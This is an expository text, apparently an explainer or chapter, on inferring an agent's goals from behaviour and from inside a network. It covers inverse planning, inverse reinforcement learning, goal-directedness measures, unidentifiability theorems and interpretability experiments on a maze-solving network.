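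To learn about the agent's goal, the experimenter has to watch what it does after the swap. Suppose there is a second closed box some distance away. An agent that leaves the lettuce to search the second box after seeing a banana hidden, but eats the lettuce after seeing lettuce hidden, is responding to the missing banana. An agent that eats the lettuce in both cases is harder to interpret. If every box in training held what the agent had seen go in, it never had a reason to learn to search. Training could include boxes that are sometimes empty, which would teach the agent that searching can lead to food without showing it the swap.

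Crespi's effect is harder to look for, because cutting the reward does not affect a frozen agent without memory between episodes. An agent that is still learning may slow down only because its stored value is falling. To find a real contrast effect, the experimenter would have to check whether the agent becomes slower than agents that had received the smaller reward all along.

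## How does inverse planning turn movements into a probability for each goal?

In inverse planning, an observer lists candidate goals, works out how an agent with each goal would move, and calculates how probable the observed movements would be under each goal. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to convert these results into a probability for each goal. The method works for any subject whose surroundings and possible moves the observer can describe, including an animal or a trained network. The most successful model on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark uses this method.

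### Two steps along a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, 30 steps from goal A at one end and 30 steps from goal B at the other, and every step costs 1. If the agent wants A, walking straight there costs 30. Taking the first step towards B raises the total to 32, because the agent then has to walk back. An agent that wants A should therefore step towards A, but real agents make mistakes, so the observer applies the Boltzmann choice rule to each step:

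P(step | goal) = exp(−β × cost via this step) / Σ exp(−β × cost via each possible step)

The "cost via this step" is the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes the step and then goes straight there. The choice sensitivity, β, sets how reliably the agent takes the lower-cost step. With β at 1, an agent that wants A steps towards it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, and an agent that wants B takes the same step with probability 0.12.

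Bayes' rule combines these figures with the prior, which is how probable each goal was before the agent moved:

P(goal | steps) = P(steps | goal) × P(goal) / Σ [P(steps | candidate) × P(candidate)], summed over all candidate goals

If A and B were equally probable beforehand, one step towards A raises A's probability to 0.88. An agent that wants A takes two such steps in a row with probability 0.776, and an agent that wants B does so with probability 0.014. After two steps, the probability of A is therefore 0.776 / (0.776 + 0.014), or 0.98.

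That confidence depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, an agent that wants A steps towards it only 55 per cent of the time, and two steps towards A raise its probability to just 0.60. The observer would need to see 20 steps towards A to be 98 per cent sure. An observer who assumes too high a β will be overconfident after a few steps. Estimating β from the movements along with the goal is safer but takes a longer recording.

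The prior also affects the result, but its influence fades faster. If the agent had gone to A on only one in ten earlier occasions, one step towards A (with β back at 1) would give A a probability of 0.45, and a second step would raise it to 0.86.

### Where is the dot going?

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals this way. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings took account of routes the dot had not taken. If a gap in the wall led to one goal but the dot went around the wall, viewers rated that goal less likely than when the wall was solid.

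Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In the simplest planning model, the agent had one fixed goal. In the second, the goal could change along the way, and in the third, the agent could visit one other place before its final goal. The fourth model involved no planning and used only which goal the dot's latest move favoured.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the dot's path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete routes to a single marked goal, some with an apparent detour. They then predicted whether the dot would go straight to the goal from a new starting place or pass through the same spot as before. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

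| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move model did almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment, because most dots headed fairly directly for a goal. The models' predictions differed when the latest move fitted A and B equally well but the dot had earlier gone past the gap that led to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these cases, which the latest-move model could not explain.

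In the third experiment, people were more likely to infer a stop when the detour was long, when no obstacle explained it, and when the dot passed through the same spot from several starting places. Inverse planning accounts for all three effects. If the final goal were the dot's only goal, every step of the detour would be a mistake, and a long series of identical mistakes is improbable.

These results are good evidence of how people attribute goals, but they do not show that the attributions are correct. The researchers designed the animated dots' routes and told viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens. The models also assumed that the agent knew the whole layout. An agent that had never noticed the gap would walk round the wall even if it wanted B, and both the model and the human viewers would wrongly rate A as the more likely goal.

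### From destinations to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the list of destinations with a reward function, which gives a number to every situation the agent could be in and so can describe an agent that likes some places a little and others a lot. The method starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it a good choice, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Engineers first used the inverse method to copy experts. In one early project they recorded a person flying a radio-controlled helicopter, estimated the rewards behind the pilot's decisions, and used those rewards to train an automatic controller.

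*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The researchers kept worms at 20 °C with plenty of food, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. The plates covered three ranges between 14 and 26 °C, and software tracked each worm for an hour. The researchers described a worm's situation by the temperature and how fast it was changing. They left out the worm's position because worms cannot sense it.

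A moving worm tends to carry on in the same direction, so not every movement reflects a preference. The model separates the two influences:

P(next situation | current one) ∝ P₀(next situation | current one) × exp(v(next situation))

P₀ is the probability that a worm would reach a situation just by drifting onwards, and v is the value of being in that situation, which reflects both future rewards and the effort of steering. If a drifting worm would be equally likely to end up in either of two situations, and one has a value 1 higher than the other, the worm will move into the better one exp(1), or about 2.7, times as often. Yamaguchi and colleagues searched for the values that made the recorded tracks most probable, assuming that similar situations have similar values.

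The values were highest at a steady 20 °C. The worms favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it, which would bring them back to 20 °C efficiently. This strategy depended on the AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature. The worms also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. Worms that had gone hungry at 20 °C avoided that temperature and seemed to use only the temperature itself, not its rate of change.

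Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the values they had inferred for the fed worms. A model with both numbers predicted the worms' next movements better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered around 20 °C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25 °C. The model did not capture the worms' sharp turns, which made up a small part of the data.

The description of the worm's situation also limits what the method could find. The test plates held no food, and the inferred values apply only to temperature and its rate of change. These values would be the same for a worm that expected food at 20 °C and one that simply preferred 20 °C. They therefore don't establish that the worms' movements are a strategy for reaching food with little energy, as Neuroscience News' *What Do Animals Want?* describes them.

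Animals in groups are harder to study because each animal's choices depend on what it expects the others to do. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward function for each animal by averaging over the likely actions of its companions. From recordings of animals foraging together, it inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, both for places and for interactions with each other. Zhang and colleagues claim only that these rewards are compatible with the behaviour, since behaviour cannot identify a unique reward function without further assumptions.

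### Is there a goal to infer?

If a ball rolls two steps down the corridor towards A, the calculation gives A a probability of 0.98, just as it did for the agent. The list of candidates does not include "no goal", so Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) added that option. Its scheme, which Langosco and colleagues later used on grid-world policies, compares explanations that cite a goal with explanations that cite a rule. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a goal of reaching the ground does, because the goal would not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. At the other extreme, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo reacts to the current board without searching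 ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with four balloons. Each candidate agent had one balloon as its goal and took an optimal step most of the time. Each candidate device chose its moves based on what was in the square ahead (six possibilities) and the direction of its last move (four possibilities). This gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules, before allowing for random errors. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigns to the path, so a lower number is better.

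| Path | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 30.3 | 64.5 |
| 100 random steps | 144.1 | 141.6 |

The straight path's gap of 6.9 means that the path is about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The 66-step path is inefficient, but it is even stronger evidence for an agent because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to lead there at all.

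The fourth row depends on the researchers' choice to let the agent change its goal partway, as Baker and colleagues had done. Without this, the agent's score was 92.1, and the device explanation would have scored better.

The last row shows a different weakness. An explanation that treats all four moves as equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than the scores of the other two explanations. But the scheme doesn't consider that explanation, so it gives "device" a probability of 0.92. Before accepting either answer, an investigator should check that the most probable explanation predicts the path better than chance.

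*Measuring Goal-Directedness* starts from that comparison with chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing. They express the goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. For any level of success at the goal, they assume the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so that the prediction contains no other assumptions about the agent. This is why they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness. In a task like a maze, the resulting behaviour follows a version of the Boltzmann rule:

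goal-directedness = the largest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions available)], summed over the agent's decisions

Suppose a mouse has to go left or right, cheese is on one side, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best choice of β gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's action is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each side an equal probability yields ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

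Doubling every utility does not change the score, because half the β then gives the same predictions. An agent scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese. The score therefore has to be reported along with whether the agent does better or worse than chance at the goal.

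MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a goal in the top right corner. Wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff. When the researchers made a good policy act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal area from one square to four and tested the best policy for each size. The scores for the true reward fell as the goal area grew, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

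They also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted each policy. These scores stayed high as the goal area grew. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policies better than the true reward did. An agent can thus act optimally for its reward and still look as though it has a narrower goal.

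Researchers need to choose the measure's outcomes carefully. If an agent's own actions count as outcomes, any agent that acts consistently gets the maximum score, because it can count as wanting to do whatever it does. If the researchers leave out the outcome that the agent is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also applies only to the situations in which they measured it. For example, a mouse that always went to the corner of a maze could score highly for pursuing cheese if the cheese was always in the corner of its training mazes.

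Unlike Orseau and colleagues' comparison, this measure does not test the goal against simple rules. The ball in the corridor would get the maximum score for A if someone counted its movements as decisions. A high score is therefore good evidence that a goal helps to predict behaviour, but an investigator still has to check whether a simple rule would predict it just as well.

### Choosing the candidates

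A goal that is missing from the list, or has a prior of zero, keeps a probability of zero whatever the agent does. If the agent in the corridor is walking towards a light switch next to A, an observer who listed only A and B will become almost certain that the goal is A. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to describe a wider range of goals.

In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent goals for a game in which the player launches a ball among bins, conveyor belts and portals, and collected 394 goals. One player wanted to lift the ball over the conveyor belts without touching the portal (5 points) and land it in the top bin (10 points), losing 5 points for hitting the portal. A list of destinations could not express this goal, because the score depends on what happens along the way. The researchers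 translated each goal into a short program that tracks a shot and returns a score.

They then tested whether a computer could tell which goal a player had been demonstrating, usually from about six shots. For each candidate goal, the computer scored all 36,000 combinations of power and angle, and gave higher-scoring shots and those close to them a higher probability. It chose correctly more often than chance with two to eight candidates, but Davidson and colleagues describe the method as "far from perfect". Part of the difficulty is that players often missed, and some may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes. The test was easier than the real problem because the right goal was always among the candidates.

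Some goals need richer descriptions. Abel and Ho discuss a proof that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation, cannot express every goal. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms that each have a red and a blue button, and its goal is to press the same colour in both. The two matching plans (red then red, blue then blue) together contain the same four presses as the two mixed plans. If each press has a fixed reward, the two pairs of plans earn the same total, so the matching plans cannot both be better than both mixed plans. An investigator who considered only such rewards and saw the agent alternate between the two matching plans would conclude that it had no preference. A reward that also depends on the previous press can express this kind of goal, as can programs like those of Davidson and colleagues and logical formulas about the order of events.

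But a longer list contains more goals that fit the route by accident. For example, any route fits the goal of visiting every square on it. Baker and colleagues deal with this by giving complicated goals a lower prior, so a goal with an extra stop becomes more probable than a simpler one only if the stop explains much of the route. They also calculated which of their four models made all the routes in each experiment most probable. This was the changing-goal model in the first two experiments and the model with a stop in the third, the same models that best matched people's answers. With enough movements, researchers can therefore use them to help decide what kind of goal to look for.

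The list of rules needs the same attention, because a short list makes goals look like better explanations than they are. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes many short programs that might explain an agent's movements, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". Bayes' rule then weights each program by how well it predicts what the agent did. In a grid world, this method predicted the next actions of both scripted agents and people more accurately than a method that inferred goals and beliefs. However, the people were acting out the same ten scripts, which favours a method that looks for scripts. Human observers were still better at predicting behaviour in some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The method predicts actions rather than inferring goals, but its programs could give Orseau and colleagues'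 devices a much wider range of rules.

The setting can also help to decide how probable each candidate should be at the start. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Context as Prior*, tried to work out whether a household cat wanted food, wanted to go out or was idling, from 212 video clips of three seconds each. They labelled the clips by what the cat did next. Their method multiplies three sets of probabilities:

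P(intent) ∝ P(intent | place) × P(intent | posture and movement) × P(intent | sound)

Suppose a cat near the door wants to go out four times as often as it idles there, but its movements and sounds together are six times as likely if it is idling. The odds that it wants to go out are then 4 to 6, a probability of 0.4.

The full method was right 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for place alone and 45.6 per cent for movement and sound without place. Place alone classified every idle cat near the bowl as hungry, while the full method made that mistake with only 3.7 per cent of them. The full method erred more often at the door, where it classified 38.7 per cent of idle cats as waiting to go out. All of the clips came from one home, and accuracy varied widely between videos, so the figures may not hold for other cats.

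An observer can base the prior for a trained network on its training history. The maze mouse's cheese was always near the corner in training, so reaching the cheese and reaching the corner should both get substantial prior probability. An observer who considered only the cheese would have to treat every run past it to the corner as a mistake, and would infer too low a β.

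## Why can the same behaviour fit many different goals?

When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, many different reward functions can explain its movements equally well. Researchers call this unidentifiability. Watching the mouse in more environments can rule out some of these functions, but more than one will remain however long the observer watches.

### Rewards that change nothing

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any recording of any agent, because if every action gets zero reward, any behaviour is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no algorithm can reliably recognise indifferent agents without misjudging some agents that have preferences, because an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one of them.

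Zero reward fits every behaviour only if the observer assumes that the agent always takes a best action and may break ties in any way. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, an indifferent agent chooses at random, so if a mouse reliably heads for the cheese, that is evidence against zero reward.

A change of units is harder to detect. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for being in four places lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which come from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Under the Boltzmann rule, the division would make choices more random, but tripling the choice sensitivity, β, would cancel this. An observer who doesn't know β therefore cannot tell an agent with strong preferences that chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences that chooses carefully. The subtraction matters only if the agent can end the episode, in which case it acts like the step penalty in Brown and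 Young's mazes.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each place a number, Φ, called its potential, and adds a bonus or penalty to every move:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place)

Engineers use such bonuses to guide an agent towards a distant reward without changing which behaviour is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates shaping with an agent that can go straight to its destination or pass through another place first. Suppose the agent earns 3 for going directly to an exit, or 0 for entering a hall and then 4 for going on to the exit. With a discount of 0.9, the hall route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent takes it.

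If the hall has a potential of −100 and the other places have a potential of 0, entering the hall earns −90 and leaving it earns 104, so the route is still worth 3.6 (−90 + 0.9 × 104). The agent behaves as before, but an observer who inferred the second set of rewards might conclude that it strongly wants to avoid entering the hall and strongly wants to leave once inside.

### What more environments can settle

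Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which includes a reward of zero everywhere and changes in the reward's units, remains no matter what experiments the observer runs. Experimental ambiguity exists because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments.

In one example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square called x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may also carry a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can help show which explanation is right. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives a rough estimate of how large y's reward is relative to x's.

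Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments to learn how much an agent values each place. The experimenter first finds the best and worst places by having the agent choose between pairs. For every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst places. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best place is 30 per cent, the place is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each experiment can test many places at once and halve the range of possible values for each, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

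Another simulation used a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls in grids of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter used a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand variants of a standard method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points. The experimenter could identify the rewards effectively by choosing each new maze according to how much it would narrow down the possibilities.

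The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. A maze-running network can see new walls, but it could not infer from its training that a particular square now leads to a gamble. It would have to learn this through more training, which might change the goal the experiment was meant to measure.

The proof also assumes that rewards are attached to places, which rules out most potential-based shaping. If rewards can depend on moves between places, no redesign of the maze can rule out shaping as long as the agent's discount stays the same. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that depend on the current situation and the action taken. It gives an exact condition for recovering the reward, up to an added constant, by watching two agents that have the same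 reward function but different environments or discounts.

The condition fails if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. A reward for sunny days adds the same amount whatever the agent chooses, so observing more agents would never reveal it.

### A perfect planner and a perfectly perverse one

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, and the observer sees only the policy it returns.

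Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner returns the policy whatever the reward function is. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pairing of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pairing, and construct three pairings that fit any policy:

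| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows the policy | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else |

Each of the three pairings needs a description of the policy and a few extra instructions. No pairing that produces the policy can be much shorter than this, because running the pairing is a way to generate the policy. The three are therefore always among the simplest pairings, although none gives a sensible account of what the agent wants.

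Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. A mouse that wants cheese and plans perfectly behaves exactly like a mouse that wants to avoid cheese but always picks the worst action for that aim. The second description needs only a few extra symbols to change the sign of both the reward and the planner, and the two changes cancel out.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pairing for a human is considerably more complex than the three in the table. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and an accurate planner would have to specify how strong this bias is in every situation. This is good evidence that the true pairing is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the true pairing could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the three pairings would be only slightly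 longer, and the reversed pairing would still fit the behaviour.

In the corridor example from inverse planning, the inferred goal depends heavily on the assumed planner. With β at 1, two steps towards A gave A a probability of 0.98. With β at −1, the agent prefers the step that takes it further from its goal, so it steps towards A 12 per cent of the time if it wants A and 88 per cent of the time if it wants B. The same two steps now give B a probability of 0.98.

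An observer who considers both values of β equally likely will keep the probability of A at 0.5 however many steps the agent takes. If the observer is initially 99 per cent sure that β is 1, the probability of A is 0.97 after two steps and approaches 0.99 after many. In this example, the observer's confidence about the goal cannot exceed their initial confidence in the agent's competence.

A third place, C, would help distinguish an agent that wants A from a perverse one that wants B, because the perverse agent might go to C instead. It would not help with a perverse agent that wants to avoid A, because that agent goes to A wherever the experimenter puts it.

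The same behaviour can also fit different goals depending on what the agent believes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

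The same ambiguity affects descriptions of goal misgeneralisation. When the maze mouse runs past the cheese to the corner, an observer can call it a competent mouse that wants the corner or an incompetent one that wants the cheese. The second description is surprisingly short if we treat the whole training procedure as the planner, because the training program and its settings take up far less space than the network's 3.5 million parameters. But the first is more useful for predicting where the mouse will go next.

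### Small errors in the assumed planner

An observer can infer the wrong goal even without assuming a perverse planner. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a slight error in the observer's assumptions about how the agent chooses (misspecification) can make the inferred rewards badly wrong.

Some mistaken assumptions are harmless. If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule and the observer assumes the wrong positive β, the inferred rewards are too large or too small but still rank all policies correctly.

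Assuming the wrong discount can cause a much larger error. Suppose an agent really loses 90 by entering the hall and earns 104 by leaving it, and its discount is 0.89. The hall route is worth −90 + 0.89 × 104 = 2.56, so the agent takes the direct route, which is worth 3. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 will infer from this choice that the hall route is worth less than 3, but at that discount the agent's true rewards make it worth 3.6. With larger potentials, the same difference of 0.01 can produce an error of any size.

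Mistakes about the environment can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for a straight move to the right and 0 for a diagonal one, while another gives −3 for the straight move and 3 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, each attempt to go right earns 1 on average under either function, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, an agent with the first reward function would go right and an agent with the second would go left.

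Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the agent's discount factor or about how actions affect the environment, no method based on the standard planners can guarantee an error below 0.5.

These are worst cases. It would be odd for an agent in a simple maze to have learned a penalty of 90 followed by a reward of 104. Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in recording an agent's policy can badly distort the inferred reward, but they note that the proof relies on agents with very weak preferences. Such an agent behaves almost randomly, so a tiny recording error can reverse its apparent preference. The results are a good reason to test an inferred reward in a new environment before relying on it, but they don't show how large the errors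 usually are.

### Is the goal in the agent or in the description?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the observer's model of it, rather than a property of the system itself. One measure the paper criticises is maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how much better than chance a goal predicts an agent's actions.

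A mouse might be looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. The measure gives the mouse a score of zero, but zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze. The same problem arises if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse wherever it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves regard these problems as technical and easy to address. A score of zero in a maze without cheese means the test could not detect the goal, just as a preference test with one option cannot detect a preference. The experimenter can put cheese in the maze and test the mouse again.

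It is hard to tell from behaviour how finely to specify an agent's goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece, or only to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or later. Someone can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. An experimenter could swap the cheese for another kind or delay the mouse's access to it. Each test would rule out some descriptions, but there would always be finer distinctions left to test.

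There may be no single correct description of a goal, but some descriptions are still better than others. Whether the mouse would run to a different cheese is a fact about the mouse, even if nobody has tested it. The observer chooses which differences to ask about, but the mouse's behaviour determines the answers. If a network has only ever seen one picture of cheese, there may be no answer to whether it "really" wants cheese or a yellow shape, beyond what it would do when shown one without the other.

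Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculation quickly becomes too large when it has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. This limits the measure in practice, but it can still be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

### How far the replies succeed

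Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. The assumption that an agent is roughly competent is one of these, so relying on it requires good grounds but does not refute the theorem.

An agent's training often gives grounds for rejecting some explanations of its behaviour. Training strengthens actions that lead to more reward than expected. A mouse that reached the cheese through a perverse planner would have to want to avoid the cheese and also choose the worst actions for doing so, with the two reversals cancelling exactly. Nothing in the training would lead it to acquire both, so this explanation is a poor one. Ordinary incompetence remains possible, as when shrinking the picture made the red line hard to see.

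Researchers also know much more about an artificial agent than about a person. They can read the simulator's code to see exactly what each action does, and look up the discount used in training. Skalse and Abate found that inference is especially sensitive to assumptions about these two things. The discount may be hard to establish afterwards if someone else trained the agent, and even a researcher's own agent may not discount future rewards exactly as the training method did. If training always rewarded two goals together, the training record also can't show which one the agent learned.

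The most useful way to choose between hypotheses about an agent's goal is to compare how well they predict new behaviour. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a mouse will reach the cheese in 80 per cent of new mazes, and another predicts 20 per cent. If the mouse reaches it in seven of ten, the results are 256 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. This is a strong reason to prefer the first, but it does not prove that the first is true, because a third hypothesis may predict the results better.

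Researchers can also predict an agent's behaviour without identifying its goal. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward function inferred from agents in some environments leads to optimal behaviour in a new one, even though the true reward remains unknown. If the same route is optimal under all the remaining candidate rewards, researchers can predict that route without knowing which candidate is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using goals for prediction, and they accept that the measures may have practical value, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

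New behaviour also counts against an explanation that only lists an agent's past moves, since the list predicts nothing in a new maze. But it can't distinguish the ordinary explanation from a better version of the pairing with zero reward, which briefly describes the mouse's behaviour as "go to the cheese" and adds that the mouse wants nothing. This version predicts exactly what the ordinary explanation predicts in every maze, and so does the pairing of a perverse planner with a wish to avoid cheese.

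These differences don't matter to an observer who only wants to predict where the mouse will go, but they do matter to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, or to know what it would do if its planning improved but its goal stayed the same. A perverse mouse that became competent would start to avoid the cheese. Nobody could have predicted this from its earlier behaviour, so any evidence of it would have to come from inside the network.

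## Can looking inside the agent settle what behaviour leaves open?

Researchers study the inside of a trained network in two ways. Decoding means predicting some quantity, such as the position of the cheese, from the network's internal activity. Intervening means changing that activity and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. Neuroscientists do much the same when they record from an animal's brain cells and when they damage or silence part of its brain.

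Silencing part of an agent's brain can reveal knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show. By the 16th day in Packard and McGaugh's plus maze, most untreated rats were repeating their old turn. That day, the experimenters injected other rats with an anaesthetic that silenced the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits. Those rats headed for the place where the food had been. They still knew the location, although the untreated rats' turns gave no sign of it.

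Artificial networks are much easier to study this way. A researcher can record every unit, change a single number, and then restore the network and run the same maze again.

Decoding usually relies on a probe, a small predictor that the researcher trains on recorded activity. A linear probe has a set of weights, w, for each possible answer. It combines them with the activity, g, and picks the answer with the highest score:

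score = w · g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Suppose two units have activity (0.2, 0.5), and the probe's weights are (2, −1) for "up" and (−1, 2) for "left". The scores are −0.1 and 0.8, so the probe outputs "left". To intervene, the researcher can add the weights for "up" to the activity, which makes it (2.2, −0.5). The scores are now 4.9 and −3.2, so the probe outputs "up". Because this change follows from the arithmetic alone, the evidence about the agent is whether it then goes up.

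### When does the mouse choose the cheese?

Mini and colleagues began with the maze mouse's behaviour. They collected 5,239 runs in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner forked at some square, and looked for features of the maze that predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The formula used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased.

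The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is a surprising predictor, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. If only the length of the walk mattered, this distance would make no difference once the number of steps was known. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. The evidence for this is modest, since the formula is still right 81.7 per cent of the time without the straight-line distance. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner, which matters most, lowers the accuracy to 75.9 per cent.

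The mouse thus seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues. To find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to these goals, the researchers tested the eleven channels that mark where the cheese is. They had picked these by eye from the 128 channels in one layer. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze.

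They then ran the mouse in one maze while replacing the activity of these eleven channels with their activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, such swaps changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases. Swaps changed it in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, but also something else. In the other 60 per cent of cases, the best move may have been the same for both positions, or other parts of the network may have kept the move from changing.

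A broader check found a smaller difference. Across every open square in 30 mazes, swaps changed the probabilities of the mouse's actions by an average of 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 per cent when it was in a random place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Averaging would hide large changes at a few forks, but the result is still weaker support than the researchers had expected.

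### Seeing the cheese and wanting it

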